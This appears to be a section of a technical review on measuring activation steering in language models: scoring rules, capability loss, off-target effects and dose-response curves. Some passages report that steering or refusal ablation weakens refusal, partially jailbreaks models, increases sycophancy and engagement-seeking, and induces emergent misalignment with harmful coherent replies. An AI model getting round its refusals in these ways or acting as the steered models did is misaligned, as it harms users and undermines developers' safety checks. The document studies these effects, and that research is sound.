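A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 has a harmonic mean of 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. For ratings of 2, 2 and 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the score is set to 0 by convention. An ordinary average would give 1.67 and 1.33, so a reply rated 0 for fluency could still get two thirds of the maximum score.

The order in which ratings are combined also affects the score. Suppose one reply is rated 2, 2, 2 and another 2, 2, 0. AxBench first takes the harmonic mean of each reply's ratings, which gives 2 and 0, and then averages these to get 1. Averaging each rating across the replies first gives 2, 2 and 1, whose harmonic mean is 1.5, and this higher score hides the fact that one of the two replies got a zero.

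The harmonic mean falls when steering damages a reply, but it also falls when the concept is weak. A reply with a weak trace of the concept in perfect English (1, 2, 2) scores 1.5, the same as a reply with a strong concept in awkward English (2, 2, 1). An untouched model scores close to 0 because it doesn't mention the concept, even though it is undamaged. *Steerable by Design* (2026) avoids this by reporting the concept rating separately and measuring damage with the harmonic mean of only the instruction and fluency ratings.

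*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* uses a stricter rule, which counts a success only if the reply is also coherent. For each reply, M is 1 if it shows the target behavior and Q is 1 if it is coherent; otherwise each is 0. The score is the average of M·Q for steering toward a behavior and the average of (1 − M)·Q for ablation. The invented Edit B cut refusals to 2 in 100 by breaking the model. If only 3 of the other 98 replies are coherent, Edit B scores 98% on a plain count of non-refusals but 3% under this rule.

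The judge's prompt lets a reply pass the coherence gate even if it is incorrect, incomplete, unhelpful or poorly reasoned. The prompt is ambiguous about replies that don't answer the question, because it first lists them as invalid but its closing instructions reserve that label for severe repetition and substantial incoherence. A high score therefore shows that the model still produces readable text, but it is only weak evidence that the model has kept its knowledge and reasoning ability.

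A low gated score can also have two different causes. When the researchers tried to ablate refusals that came from an instruction to refuse everything, Llama 3.1 8B kept refusing, while Qwen 2.5 3B refused less but often became incoherent. The paper plots the share of incoherent replies separately, so readers can tell the two failures apart.

In its tests of personality traits, *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) adjusts each method's strength until the average coherence rating is close to 80. It then compares how much of the trait each method produces, rather than using a combined score. Methods with similar coherence ratings could still differ in how much knowledge they destroy.

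### Auto Steer and prompting on MMLU

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured behavior, coherence and accuracy on the same replies. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user describes a behavior, and the tool generates examples with and without it. The tool then finds internal features that distinguish the two sets and returns a list of features and the values to set them to. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many directions, each ideally corresponding to one recognizable concept.

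The researchers wrote 14 descriptions of behaviors, including "funny", "professional and formal" and "misleading and ambiguous". They drew three random questions from each MMLU subject, for a total of 171, and had Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B reason in writing before answering. Each model answered under four conditions: the plain question, the question with the description added to the prompt, Auto Steer, and both together. Each model gave 9,576 replies. GPT-4o-mini rated coherence from 1 to 5. It also rated the behavior on a scale up to 5, using criteria it had derived from each description. A reply without a properly marked answer counted as wrong.

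| | Plain question | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: behavior | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B: coherence | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 8B: MMLU accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 70B: behavior | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B: coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| 70B: MMLU accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

In the paper's headline comparison, accuracy falls from 66% with prompting to 46% with Auto Steer on the smaller model, and from 87% to 73% on the larger one. Compared with the unmodified model given the plain question, the losses are slightly smaller, at 17.8 and 12.1 points, but still far too large to be noise. Random guessing would get 25%, so the smaller model lost nearly half of its margin over chance.

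Auto Steer closed about a quarter of the gap between the starting behavior score and the maximum on both models, but it reduced the smaller model's coherence much more. The smaller model's coherence fell about 65% of the way from its starting value to the lowest rating, and the larger model's fell about 27% of the way.

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting strikes the best balance. They also attribute the damage to the steering mechanism rather than the behaviors, because prompting for the same 14 behaviors did no damage. The accuracy figures support the first conclusion as far as damage goes, but prompting also changed behavior little, especially on the larger model, where the behavior score rose by 0.02. An intervention with almost no effect will usually have almost no side effects, so the comparison would be more convincing at a matched level of behavior. On the smaller model,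 a better argument against using Auto Steer alone is that adding the prompt to it gave more of the behavior, higher coherence and higher accuracy.

The averages also combine behaviors that had little room to increase with behaviors that increased a lot. Exam answers already sound professional, and they scored 4.9 out of 5 for professionalism before steering. Scores for humor and emotion started near 1 and mostly rose to between 4 and 5 under Auto Steer, but steering toward these behaviors was among the most damaging to accuracy. On the smaller model, accuracy was 32.2% with steering toward humor, 24.7% (about chance level) with steering toward an educational tone, and 60.8% with steering toward concise answers.

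Across individual replies, coherence and accuracy correlated at about 0.30 on both models. Replies rated near 1 for coherence were right 30–35% of the time, and those rated 5 were right 70–90% of the time. A judge's coherence rating therefore gives some warning of lost ability, but it is too weakly related to accuracy to replace a test with known answers. Some of the correlation may come from the scoring rule, because incoherent replies often lacked the answer marker and so counted as wrong even if the model had worked out the right answer.

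The researchers tested only one family of models, didn't check the judge against human ratings, and ran Auto Steer only at the settings Goodfire recommends. Most users would encounter those settings, but a weaker one might have kept much of the behavior with less damage.

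## Measuring changes in behaviors that were not the target

A steered model can keep its scores on MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval and still behave differently toward its users, because those tests don't measure whether it has begun to flatter people, drift to one side politically, or answer dangerous questions it used to refuse. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) measured abilities and conduct in the same experiments. Scores on reasoning tests changed by less than 2% on average, while measures of social behavior (such as flattery) and of moral and political judgment changed by more than 10% on Llama 3.1 8B and by about 5% on two smaller models.

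One reason steering changes untargeted behaviors is that a difference-in-means vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts. If the examples of concise answers are also colder, the vector steers toward coldness as well. Siu and colleagues suggest a deeper reason, that models represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Their experiments did not test this hypothesis.

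### Reading a cross-effect matrix

A cross-effect matrix shows how steering each behavior changes every other one. Each row is a behavior researchers steered, and each column is one they measured. The values below are invented and are in points on a judge's scale.

| Steered behavior | Change in thoroughness | Change in admitting uncertainty | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | +0.9 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
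| Admitting uncertainty | −0.2 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Refusal | −0.5 | +0.1 | +1.2 |

In a matrix with one row per intervention and one column per behavior, the diagonal holds the target effects and every other cell holds an off-target effect. A row shows the side effects of one intervention, and a column shows how easily other interventions disturb one behavior. Most steering papers report a single row with a few columns.

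### Sixty-seven behaviors in three models

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* fills in a matrix of this kind for 67 behaviors, from empathy and humor to caution about numbers and strictness in refusing. The researchers built a vector for each behavior from about 50 pairs of prompts. They steered with a vector only if it reliably changed the behavior it was built for, but they measured all 67 behaviors, including those they could not steer.

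The researchers steered at five strengths and generated four replies at each strength to each of 96 prompts. The prompts came from six sets, including coding questions, messages from upset customers and borderline-harmful requests, because a change in a behavior can appear only on prompts that give the behavior a chance to occur. A judge model scored every reply on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to score against strength. They then averaged the slopes and multiplied by the width of the range of strengths. An average slope of 5 points per unit of strength over a range 0.08 wide gives an entry of 0.4.

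They set each range as wide as possible without raising perplexity by more than 20% or making the text repetitive. The side effects therefore occurred in text that had passed a fluency check, with a few exceptions on the smallest model.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviors steered | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Share of possible side effects that were statistically significant | 33% | 49% | 50% |
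| Median size of the significant ones (points) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of the significant ones above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

On average, steering one behavior shifted between 22 and 33 of the other 66. Most of the shifts were small. They were measured over a range of strengths that runs from steering away from a behavior to steering toward it, so someone who steers in only one direction would presumably see about half the listed change. A few shifts were large. For example, steering Gemma 3 4B toward clearly explaining its policies raised its tendency to volunteer unrequested help by 1.09 points.

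The count of 22 to 33 also overstates how many separate things went wrong. A single pattern explained about 64% of the variation in each matrix. Steering made replies either more elaborate, with more examples, explanation and initiative, or more terse, and the judge recorded this one shift as changes in many behaviors. Reply length accounted for at most 19% of the variation, so the pattern is not just a change in length. Roughly half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed the pattern. On the two Gemma models, more than half of the measured change in the core safety behaviors lay outside it, so a developer who corrects for verbosity would still miss that change.

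The matrix depends heavily on the judge. A second judge from a different model family ranked replies almost identically (a correlation of 0.93). But when one of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, agreement with the judge reached the threshold they had set in advance for only four behaviors.

### Opposite effects and forecasts

Steering Gemma 3 4B toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the behavior pairs where both were significant. Most of these opposite-sign pairs passed a stricter test, including all 39 on Gemma 3 4B and 46 of 53 on Qwen.

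Cosine similarity between steering vectors is an unreliable guide to side effects, although a common shortcut is to expect them only where two vectors point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't predict cases where steering toward A raises B but steering toward B lowers A. The vector that produces a behavior can also differ from the one that best detects it. Suppose that v_A = (1, 0) steers toward A and v_B = (0, 1) steers toward B, and that detectors for the two behaviors take the dot product of the activation with r_A = (1, −1) and r_B = (1, 1). Adding either steering vector raises its own detector by 1. Adding v_A also raises the detector for B by 1, whereas adding v_B lowers the detector for A by 1. The steering vectors have a cosine similarity of 0, which would suggest no side effect in either direction. In the real matrices, the best similarity measure explained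 at most 23% of the variation.

The researchers' own forecast uses both kinds of vector. It also uses a matrix W, learned from unsteered replies, that estimates how a change at the steered layer appears four or five layers later:

predicted effect of steering i on behavior j = (W·v_i)·r_j

Fitting the predictor took at most about 2,000 unsteered replies per model, compared with roughly 128,000 steered replies for the full matrix. The researchers tested it on held-out behaviors, checking the 10% of side effects it predicted would be largest. It got the direction right for 68%, 78% and 71% of them on the three models. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50–58% of the time.

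That comparison makes the forecast look better than it is. Plain cosine similarity, scored on its own top tenth, got 66%, 75% and 67% of the directions right, and the gap was within the noise on every model. The forecast has a clearer advantage in ranking all the side effects of an intervention, where its correlation with the measured ranking was 0.27–0.39, compared with 0.14–0.28 for cosine similarity. Both are far below the maximum of about 0.8 to 0.9 that measurement noise allows.

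The forecast was also poor at finding the biggest effects, with only about a fifth of them in the top tenth of its predictions. How far a behavior moves depends mainly on the behavior itself, and ranking behaviors by how much they had moved under other interventions identified the largest effects better. A developer could use these forecasts to choose what to test first, but not as a substitute for testing.

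### Side effects across safety benchmarks

*SteeringSafety*, first posted in 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, has fewer columns but uses established benchmarks for most of them. Siu and colleagues assembled 18 datasets covering nine areas, including refusal, social bias, hallucination (stating things that are false or unsupported), social behavior and reasoning. They steered toward five goals: less refusal, less explicit bias, less implicit bias, fewer hallucinations that contradict a supplied text, and fewer that invent facts when no text is supplied.

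They compared five methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Two were forms of ablation, one plain and one with the correction that restores the normal amount of the component. The others added vectors, built either by Contrastive Activation Addition or from the direction in which activations vary most. They measured the target effect as a headroom fraction and summarized the side effects in a single number:

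entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)² over the off-target datasets)

If four off-target scores change by +1, −1, 0 and −12 points, the entanglement is about 6.0, while the average absolute change is 3.5. Squaring usefully gives more weight to the one large failure, but it also counts an improvement as much as a harm of the same size.

Social behaviors degraded the most, by up to 76%. Ablating refusal consistently made them worse, especially sycophancy and attempts to keep the user talking. It also cut scores on a test of everyday moral judgment by up to 26%. Llama became much more willing to endorse toxic statements and did much worse on the moral test, while Qwen hardly changed on either. Earlier work had looked for side effects of refusal ablation mainly on TruthfulQA, where accuracy falls. Siu and colleagues found substantial changes on almost everything except GPQA,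 a set of expert-level questions that a developer might use to show that an edit did no harm.

Steering against hallucination also changed political opinions. Depending on the model, agreement with left-leaning statements rose by as much as 28% or fell by as much as 25%. Steering can change other behaviors even when it has little effect on its target. Bias steering closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, but it still changed hallucination rates in two of the models.

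Siu and colleagues had already screened out some damage before reporting all these results, by discarding any setting whose KL divergence on ordinary instructions exceeded 0.1. No direction passed this filter for plain ablation of refusal on Gemma. Without the filter, target effects were larger for refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. Applying the intervention only to prompts that resembled the target prompts reduced entanglement for refusal and hallucination, but worked poorly for bias because the test prompts looked too much like ordinary ones.

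Small entanglement figures are hard to interpret because each social-behavior dataset has only about 110 prompts. If an unchanged model showed a behavior on half of them, two independent runs would typically differ by almost 7 points, and squaring the differences turns that noise into apparent entanglement. Reusing the same prompts should reduce the noise. Noise could not plausibly produce a 76% drop, but an average of 5% is less secure.

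The study also divides effectiveness, the share of the remaining gap closed, by entanglement, but this ratio can mislead when comparing interventions with different goals. One method scored 7.05 for reducing bias on Gemma, close to the 6.70 that plain ablation scored for removing refusal on Llama. If a model already gets 90% on a bias test, closing a tenth of the remaining gap gains one point, and a ratio of 7 means that other scores moved by 1.4 points, which is more than the gain. If a model complies with almost no harmful requests, closing 60% of the gap raises compliance by nearly 60 points, and the same ratio means that other scores moved by about 9 points, much less than the gain.

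### Harmless goals and refusal

In the hallucination experiments, steering Llama to stop contradicting supplied texts unintentionally left it partially jailbroken, more biased and less reliable on moral questions, even when the researchers steered it only on relevant prompts.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* summarizes a group of studies, including *Steering Externalities* (Xiong and colleagues, 2026) and *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov and colleagues, 2025), as showing that steering toward benign compliance or a particular output style can weaken refusal. This matters most for developers who have no interest in safety research. If they steer a model to follow formatting requests more readily and then test only its knowledge, arithmetic and fluency, its refusal rate on harmful requests could fall by half without changing any of those scores.

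Published results conflict on whether a vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicts how steering with it will affect refusal. In the 67-behavior matrices, the correlation between that overlap and the measured effect on refusal was slightly negative on all three models (−0.22 to −0.11), and the data ruled out the moderate positive correlation that a safety check would need. Testing refusal directly is more dependable. The test should include both harmful requests and harmless ones that only sound alarming, because steering can make a model refuse too much as well as too little. Such a test still doesn't cover jailbreaks, which the 67-behavior study did not test either.

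### When the total improves for the wrong reason

A benchmark can measure the right behaviors and still hide changes in them by merging them into one score. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, aggregate scores hid the misdirected steering against stereotypes. An invented benchmark shows how this can happen. A model completes each of 100 sentences with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped or an unrelated ending. The score is the share of related endings multiplied by a balance term, which is 1 when stereotyped and anti-stereotyped endings are equally common and 0 when only one kind appears, whichever kind it is.

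| | Stereotyped | Anti-stereotyped | Unrelated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 45 | 30 | 25 | 0.60 |
| Edit 1 | 36 | 39 | 25 | 0.72 |
| Edit 2 | 54 | 36 | 10 | 0.72 |

Edit 1 did what its designer wanted. Edit 2 only made the model stay on topic, and the model now produces more stereotyped endings than before. Reporting the three counts would have shown this difference.

### Completeness and selectivity

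Behavioral tests can miss an off-target change if no prompt brings it out. Researchers who study causal probing look for changes in the activations instead. A probe is a classifier that reads a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, from a model's activations. Causal probing alters the property there and observes the effect on the output. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) define two requirements for the alteration, completeness (how fully it transforms the target property) and selectivity (how little it disturbs other properties). Completeness would correspond to the diagonal of a cross-effect matrix and selectivity to the rest of the row, but both describe the model's internal representations rather than its behavior.

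Canby and colleagues measure both with separate validation probes, trained on different data from the ones that guide the intervention. They compare probabilities using total variation distance, d, which for a property with two values is just the difference in the probability of one value:

completeness = 1 − d(target property after, goal)

selectivity = 1 − d(other property after, other property before) / largest possible d

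Suppose an intervention tries to turn a singular subject into a plural one, and the probe afterwards gives "plural" a probability of 0.8. The goal was 1, so completeness is 0.8. If the aim was instead to remove the property, the goal is 0.5, which favors neither singular nor plural. The probability is 0.3 away from that goal. The formula for removal doubles this distance so that scores still run from 0 to 1, which gives a completeness of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Suppose the probability that a different noun is plural also falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The largest possible change was 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.67. An intervention that did nothing would have perfect selectivity but low completeness. The harmonic mean of the two scores, which Canby and colleagues call reliability, is 0.73 for the first intervention and 0.50 for the second.

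They tested six methods on BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. In sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the target property was whether the subject (boy) was singular or plural, and the other property was whether the nearer noun (keys) was singular or plural. The table shows three of the methods at their most reliable settings in the last layer.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
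|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves the activation to the other value, along linear directions | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Moves it to the other value, guided by a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the property by deleting linear directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

Every method traded one quality against the other, and none was reliable in all layers. Nonlinear methods did better than linear ones in the first nine layers, and AlterRep did best in the last three. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that when an intervention has low selectivity and damages other representations, a researcher can't tell whether a change in behavior came from the target property or from the damage.

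The numbers for BERT may not carry over to chat models, and a selectivity score covers only the properties probed, in this case one. The contrast between AlterRep and INLP is still relevant to ablation. Both used the same classifiers, but shifting the activation to the property's other value worked far better than deleting the property. Canby and colleagues suspect that deletion itself is the problem. A sentence can have a singular or plural subject but not one without number, so the validation probes were never trained on activations like those INLP produces. INLP's low completeness may therefore mean either that the information survived or that the probe's output was unreliable because the activation was unlike its training data.

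## How effect and damage grow with intervention strength

A steering vector's target effect, capability loss and off-target effects all change with its strength. A dose-response curve plots one of these measures against strength. Some interventions have no usable range of strengths, because the model's text becomes incoherent before the behavior changes much.

### Three common shapes

Some dose-response curves rise and then level off, some rise and then fall, and some stay flat up to a threshold and then change quickly. A single vector can produce all three, depending on what the researcher measures.

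*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* derives the first two shapes in a simplified model, where each concept is a separate set of tokens and the model has learned its training data perfectly. With a difference-in-means vector, each token's response to steering depends on one number, M. This is the token's average log-probability on prompts with the concept minus its average log-probability on prompts without it. At strength a, the token's probability is

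p_a(token) = p(token)·e^(a·M(token)) / (the sum of the same product over all tokens)

The table below applies this formula to an invented example of steering toward joy with a vocabulary of three words. M is 0 for "the", 2 for "happy" and 3 for "joyful".

| Strength | "the" | "happy" | "joyful" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 37.7% | 11.4% | 49.0% |
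| 2 | 9.1% | 49.9% | 41.0% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 30.7% | 68.5% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 5.7% | 94.3% | 100.0% |

The total probability of the concept's words rises and levels off, while the probability of "happy" rises and then falls. A word gains probability only while its M is above the average M of the model's current predictions. Steering keeps raising that average by moving probability toward words with a high M, so only the word with the highest M keeps rising. In this example, the average passes the M of "happy", which is 2, at a strength of about 1.7, and from there "happy" loses probability to "joyful".

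The paper also proves that the probabilities of words outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than those of words inside it. The researchers conclude that some intermediate strength should make the model favor the concept before its predictions collapse onto a few words. At strength 2, the toy model uses two different words for joy, and by strength 5 it has almost stopped using one of them. Strength 5 would still score higher on a count of joyful words.

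An effect can appear to have a threshold because it is measured by counting sampled replies. If a word starts at a probability of 0.01% and each unit of strength adds 1 to its log-odds, its probability is 0.5% at strength 4, 4% at strength 6, 23% at strength 8 and 69% at strength 10. Someone who samples 50 replies at each strength would probably see no effect up to strength 4 and then a sudden one, even though each unit of strength added the same amount to the log-odds. Damage can also have a threshold, as when knowledge-test accuracy fell sharply in Anthropic's feature-steering experiments.

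### Why damage starts slowly

For small strengths, the same theory gives the rise in cross-entropy loss as

rise in loss ≈ ½·V·a²

where V is the variance of M across the model's next-token predictions, averaged over contexts. Because the formula has no term in plain a, doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the damage. The target effect only doubles. In the toy vocabulary, a strength of 0.1 raises the share of joy words by 2.1 points and the loss by 0.002, and a strength of 0.2 raises them by 4.5 points and 0.009. Weak steering is therefore cheap relative to what it achieves, and each further unit costs more than the last.

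Steering necessarily harms performance on text that the model was trained on and has fitted perfectly, because any change to its predictions there makes them worse. On other text, steering can lower the loss, so this result does not support the researchers' conclusion that steering necessarily harms overall performance.

At very high strengths the loss stops rising. Transformers rescale the final activations to a standard size before they compute token probabilities, so a huge added vector outweighs everything else, and the model gives nearly the same next-token probabilities whatever the prompt was. A loss curve that flattens at high strength is therefore a sign that the model has little left to damage, rather than a sign of a stable operating region.

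The researchers tested these predictions on eleven language models, from a few million to several billion parameters, with 12 concepts that included joy, depression and evil. In every model, loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero strength and flat at the extremes. For the concept curves, they sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at every strength and asked Gemma 3 12B whether the concept was present. Gemma had also written the example texts for the vectors, but the researchers checked the curves with other judges.

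Most concept curves rose and leveled off as predicted. The exceptions were at some layers and strengths where a punctuation mark became the most likely next token and the output degenerated, for example into a string of hyphens. The theory does not account for this.

### Trait scores that peak and fall

When a judge scores whole replies, the target effect often falls at high strength. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, Bas and Novak tried coefficients from 1 to 20 on 50 behaviors, always at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. The trait score rose at first, peaked at a low to moderate strength and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell steeply from the start and approached zero at the largest coefficients.

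The falling trait score is consistent with the theory because they concern different quantities. A reply that repeats "joyful" two hundred times gets the highest possible score for its share of joy words, but a judge looking for a joyful personality may find no personality in it.

Different behaviors peaked at different steering strengths. Most trait scores declined over the tested range, but a minority, mainly formatting habits, gained from stronger steering. Persona archetypes (such as a pirate or a vegan advocate) and style cues reached the highest peaks at modest coefficients, while personality traits had lower peaks and declined sooner. This ranking is less certain than the shape of the curves, because in the same paper's comparison with prompting, steering averaged 90.8 for personality traits and only 67.1 for persona archetypes.

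Bas and Novak also varied the number of examples used to compute each vector. With few examples, trait scores peaked at a lower coefficient and then fell, while with more examples they kept growing over a wider range and quality collapsed at a higher coefficient. The paper plots this only for the vegan persona, so it's unclear how general the pattern is. A plausible reason is that a small sample leaves more random error in the vector, and a higher coefficient multiplies the error along with the signal. If so, a narrow usable range may partly reflect a poorly estimated vector, and more data would help.

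### Too weak or too broken

A low score at one steering strength can mean that the steering had little effect or that it made the replies incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by testing a range of strengths on Qwen3.5-27B. The study concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. The steering vectors came from the difference between a model trained this way and the original. Each steered model answered 313 harmful requests, and the score is the share of all replies that were both harmful and coherent (above 50 on a coherence scale of 0 to 100).

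| Strength | Harmful and coherent replies | Coherent replies | Average coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 313 (0.32%) | 313 of 313 | 94.1 |
| 3 | 40 of 313 (12.78%) | 63 of 313 | 26.4 |
| 5 | 0 of 313 (0%) | 4 of 313 | 4.3 |

The scores at strengths 1 and 5 are nearly the same. At strength 1, the model wrote normal text and the vector was too weak to change its behavior. At strength 5, it produced stray formatting marks or almost nothing, and 99% of its replies failed the coherence test. Cao and colleagues warn against concluding from the score alone that the model became safe again at high strength.

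The score rose from 8.63% at strength 2 to a peak of 37.38% at 2.5, then fell by two thirds to 12.78% at 3. The fall came mainly from broken text, since the vector still worked at strength 3, where 40 of the 63 coherent replies (63%) were harmful. That 63% can't be extended to all 313 requests, because the requests the model could still answer coherently may differ from the rest.

With only five strengths tested, the true peak could lie anywhere between 2 and 3, and steps this wide could easily miss a narrow usable range. Cao and colleagues do not claim that one strength is best in every case.

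### Relative strength

These studies use strengths of 1 to 5, 1 to 20 and, in the theory paper's token experiments, up to 200. These numbers can't be compared because each coefficient multiplies a vector whose length depends on the behavior, the layer and the model, and the result is added to activations whose length also varies.

Raj deals with this by reporting relative strength, which is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the activations at that layer:

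relative strength = |a|·‖v‖ / (average ‖x‖)

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector before scaling, and the average runs over activations x from the unsteered model at the same layer. Suppose one model has activations of length 20 and a steering vector of length 4. A coefficient of 2 adds a vector of length 8, for a relative strength of 0.4. In a second model the activations have length 200 and the vector has length 10, so the same coefficient gives a relative strength of 0.1. Matching the first model would take a coefficient of 8.

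Relative strength also affects how far the added vector turns the activation. If the two are at right angles, a relative strength of 0.2 turns the activation by about 11 degrees, and a strength of 1 turns it by 45 degrees. The angle matters because transformer layers rescale their inputs, which removes much of the information about length but keeps the direction.

In Raj's experiments, relative strength correlated strongly with one kind of damage, the rise in loss on Wikipedia text. The rank correlation was 0.82 across 56 steered settings on four models, and within single models it ranged from 0.56 for Llama 2 to 0.91 for Llama 3.1. The correlation with lost accuracy on GSM8K, the math test, was weaker, at 0.57.

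Interventions of equal relative strength can still have different effects. Raj also steered with one behavior's vector and measured the effect on six other behaviors, using a relative strength of 0.2 at seven depths in each model. The average shift, on a probability scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.036 roughly 42% of the way through the model and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. Researchers therefore have to find the usable range separately for each model and layer, and relative strength mainly makes the results comparable afterwards.

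### One strength for many inputs

Even within one model and layer, the steering strength required varies by input. In the theory, the strength at which a word's probability peaks depends on the prompt. For example, if the starting probability of "joyful" in the toy vocabulary is lowered from 1% to 0.1% and the difference is added to "the", the peak for "happy" moves from a strength of 1.7 to 2.5.

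The same problem affects whole replies. For example, steering might work without breaking the text at strengths 1 to 3 on one prompt, 2 to 5 on a second, and 4 to 6 on a third. A strength of 2.5 is too weak for the third prompt, and a strength of 4.5 breaks the text on the first. No single strength works on all three, so the best possible success rate is two thirds, even though the vector works on every prompt at some strength. *Noise Out, Bias In* (Hashmi, Ranjan et al., 2026) describes the same dilemma in diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked words. A fixed strength is either too weak for resistant inputs or high enough to ruin the output on others.

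An average dose-response curve can't distinguish this case from a vector that works moderately well on every input. Plotting the share of inputs whose outputs are unchanged, successfully steered or broken at each strength would separate the two. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* recommends choosing the strength for each prompt, but leaves a principled rule for doing so to future work, so most researchers still have to pick one strength and accept that it's wrong for some inputs.

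### Choosing a strength within a capability budget

Raj's frontier method is a procedure for choosing that one strength within a stated limit on damage. The first step is to choose the layer, based only on the target behavior. Raj steered at every layer with strengths of −1 and +1, then tried nine strengths from −2 to 2 at each layer in a nine-layer window around the most responsive one. Raj chose the layer with the largest combined gains from steering toward and away from the behavior.

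At that layer, the researcher tests every strength on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text). For each benchmark, the researcher takes the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy, so a measured fall of 2.4 ± 1.9 points counts as a fall of 4.3 points. None of the three falls may exceed a set limit, such as 3 percentage points. Among the strengths that pass, the researcher picks the one with the largest gain in the target behavior. Strength 0 is always an option, so the result can be no steering.

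In the invented example below, the benchmark columns show the lower ends of the intervals, in percentage points.

| Strength | Gain in target behavior | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | Incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +4 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.7 | 0% |
| 1.0 | +9 | −1.1 | −1.4 | −2.1 | 2% |
| 1.5 | +14 | −1.9 | −2.3 | −4.3 | 5% |
| 2.0 | +12 | −5.5 | −6.1 | −9.0 | 9% |

With a budget of 1 point, only strength 0.5 passes, for a gain of 4. A budget of 3 points allows strength 1.0 and a gain of 9, and a budget of 5 points allows strength 1.5 and a gain of 14. If we had averaged the three benchmarks, strength 1.5 would have passed at 3 points, since its average is −2.8. The average would have hidden the larger possible loss on HellaSwag. With a budget of 10 points, strength 1.5 is still the best choice, because the gain is smaller at 2.0.

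The researcher then freezes the layer and strength and repeats the tests on data not used to choose them. The setting passes if the whole confidence interval for the gain is above zero and all three benchmarks are still within the 5-point limit. If strength 1.5 now lowers the HellaSwag score by 5.2 points, the 5-point claim has failed. The researcher may not then switch to strength 1.0, because that would turn the second data set into another round of tuning.

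Raj used the method to steer seven behaviors in both directions in four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, giving 56 combinations at each budget.

| Budget | Nonzero strength chosen | Survived the retest | Share of nonzero choices | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The published survival rates, in the fourth column, make the 1-point budget look better than it was, because the method set the strength to 0, meaning no intervention, in 32 of the 56 combinations. Raising the budget from 1 point to 3 helped far more than raising it from 3 to 5.

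Capability loss caused most of the failures at the strictest limit. Of the 24 nonzero settings, 23 kept their gain on the new data, but only 9 stayed within the capability limit. Over all 109 distinct settings, the average gain was 12.5 points on the tuning data and 12.4 on the new data. Control directions that lacked the target meaning produced almost no gain. With a 3-point limit, 12 of 14 settings passed on Qwen2.5 but only 8 of 14 on Mistral.

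Part of the failure at 1 point is probably statistical, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose a harmless edit changes 4% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, half for the better and half for the worse. Accuracy stays the same, but the confidence interval extends about 1 point either way, so its lower end falls below −1 about half the time on each of three benchmarks. A setting that passed the first test was probably a little lucky and would need the same luck again. The 37.5% survival rate is therefore weak evidence that steering usually lowers accuracy by more than a point, though it does suggest that tests of this size can't support claims about losses that small.

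The method picks the layer before looking at capabilities, so another layer might give nearly the same gain for less damage. The budget covers only the chosen benchmarks, which are all multiple-choice. The settings chosen under the 3-point budget lowered GSM8K accuracy by an average of 10.2 points and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.6%. With only 64 math questions per setting, just 14 of the 56 drops were statistically distinguishable from zero, but an average that large is hard to dismiss. Multiple-choice tests also could not have revealed that, under two of the Llama 3.1 settings, some responses to open-ended prompts ran on until they hit a limit of 4,096 tokens (7 of 24 prompts for one setting and 5 of 24 for the other).

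### A limit on incoherent replies

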